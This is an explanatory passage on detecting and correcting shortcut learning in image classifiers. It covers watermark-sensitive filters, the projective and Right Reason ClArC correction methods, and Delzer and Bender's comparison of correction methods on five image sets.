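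They then set the 20 most relevant filters in the band to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. The filters had helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive, so it must also have used other features. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network works properly on safes without watermarks. One photograph is weak evidence for that, and they found another case in which the prediction depended strongly on such an artifact. The experiment also does not show whether a watermark could make the network mistake some other object for a safe.

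Next, they searched in the opposite direction, from one of these filters (number 361) to the classes in which it was most relevant. They found watermarks in photographs of screws, mosquito nets and can openers, as well as the safes, whistles and mops mentioned earlier. Conditional maps confirmed that the filter's relevance came from the lettering. The watermarks are easy to miss, which may be how so many of them got into the dataset.

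But the filter also responds to legitimate features, such as a puma's whiskers or a spider's web, and setting it to zero would remove this evidence along with the response to watermarks. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest that correcting only the affected classes may be better than pruning the filter.

### Ways to correct a network

Zeroing a unit is the simplest correction, but it affects every class and removes everything the unit detects. It also leaves any part of the shortcut that other units encode. The ClArC (Class Artifact Compensation) methods instead look for a direction in a layer's activations that represents the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain and test two of these methods in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

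Both need images of the same class with and without the shortcut. One way to find the direction is to subtract the average activations of the images without it from the average of those with it. Scaling the result to length one gives a vector *v*. The projective version, P-ClArC, then adds a step to the network that changes the activations *a* of every image:

corrected *a* = *a* − (*v* · *a* − *v* · *z*) *v*

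Here *z* is the average activation vector of images without the shortcut. Suppose the layer has two units, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *z* = (1, 1.5). An image with activations (6, 4) has a value of 6.8 along *v*, while the average for clean images is 1.8. Subtracting 5*v* removes this difference and changes the activations to (3, 0). The image now has the clean average along *v* and keeps its component perpendicular to *v*, whereas zeroing both units would have removed that component too.

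The projection works well only if the shortcut and the legitimate features lie in roughly perpendicular directions. It also applies to every class, so for a filter like 361 it could still suppress the puma's whiskers. Reactive ClArC, a version too recent for the study, makes the suppression conditional.

RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the shortcut:

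loss = classification loss + λ · (gradient of *m* · *f*(*a*) along *v*)²

The vector *f*(*a*) contains the logits, and *m* has one entry per class. Setting an entry to zero exempts that class from the penalty, so one could correct "safe" and leave "puma" alone. At the feature layer, the gradient of class *k*'s logit is the weight vector *wₖ*. If *m* selects only class *k*, the penalty is (*wₖ* · *v*)², which pushes *wₖ* toward being orthogonal to the direction *v*.

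Selecting a single class, however, can leave the shortcut in place. Subtracting (*wₖ* · *v*) *v* from the weights of every class brings the penalty to zero but changes all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Filling *m* with random values of 1 and −1, which the method's developers found to work better, prevents this if the signs keep changing during training. But the penalty then discourages every class from using the feature, even where that use is legitimate.

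Other methods penalise relevance itself in parts of the image that should not matter, such as a watermark. Reveal to Revise, a 2023 framework by Pahde and colleagues, combines such penalties with ClArC in a repeated cycle that finds a shortcut, locates it in the images, corrects the network and checks it again. The last step is important because training can reduce the penalty while the network still relies on the shortcut, as in the skin lesion experiment by Hesse and colleagues.

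### An independent comparison

Delzer and Bender tested the corrections on five sets of images, each with a different shortcut:

- Squares: the brightness of a small square determines the class, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- Smiling: faces with a watermark that is bolder for one class.
- Blond: faces, with gender as the shortcut for hair colour.
- Camelyon17: tissue with or without breast cancer metastases, with the colour cast of each hospital's images as the shortcut.
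- Follicles: ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with their size as the shortcut.

They made two versions of the first four sets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut indicates the correct class in 98 percent of images. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut appears in half the images of one class and 2 percent of the other. The rarest combinations of class and shortcut therefore have eight training images and two validation images. They left Follicles with its original, less extreme imbalance.

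For each set, they trained a ResNet-18 and tried to correct it with five methods. Besides P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, these were:

- DFR, which retrains the output layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO, which retrains the whole network with extra weight on the groups it handles worst.
- CFKD, which alters images until the classifier changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

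The table gives worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of class and shortcut. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Images | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 | 4.8 | 50.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
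| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 14.3 | 65.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 42.7 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 55.8 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 | 60.5 | 75.6 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

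Only the two ClArC methods improved on the uncorrected network in every row. Averaged over the rows, CFKD reached 63 percent and RR-ClArC 61, while P-ClArC and Group DRO both reached 48. The conditions favoured CFKD, because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally uses images held back from training, but here it had to reuse training images. The network already classified nearly all of these correctly, so there was little left to learn from them.

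In practice, nobody knows the group labels in advance, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images with similar relevance, either at the pixels or in a hidden layer. If some images of a class form a separate cluster, the network may be recognising them by a shortcut.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares but poorly on most of the other sets. In the symmetric Smiling set, it picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only 6 did. It gave no usable labels for either Blond set, where the images tended to cluster by background colour instead of gender. In one Camelyon17 set, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some images, which may have been a real shortcut but was not the one being looked for. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the clusters usually had to be drawn by hand on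 a two-dimensional plot.

With these labels, RR-ClArC still reached 75 and 74 percent on the two Squares sets, but it fell to 13 percent on symmetric Smiling and did worse than the uncorrected network on asymmetric Camelyon17 and Follicles. Part of the problem was how Delzer and Bender chose among many settings. They used a validation set with two images in each of the rarest groups, some of them mislabelled. On Smiling, one of the settings they rejected would have worked about as well as the best setting did with true labels.

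These results involve relevance only through SpRAy, which was reliable only for the simplest shortcut. Although Delzer and Bender call ClArC and CFKD "XAI-based", P-ClArC works with activations, RR-ClArC with gradients and CFKD with altered images. The study did not test Achtibat and colleagues' approach of zeroing units selected by relevance. All its tasks had just two classes, both affected by the shortcut, so it also did not test whether RR-ClArC can remove the watermark's effect on "safe" while keeping the effect of whiskers on "puma".
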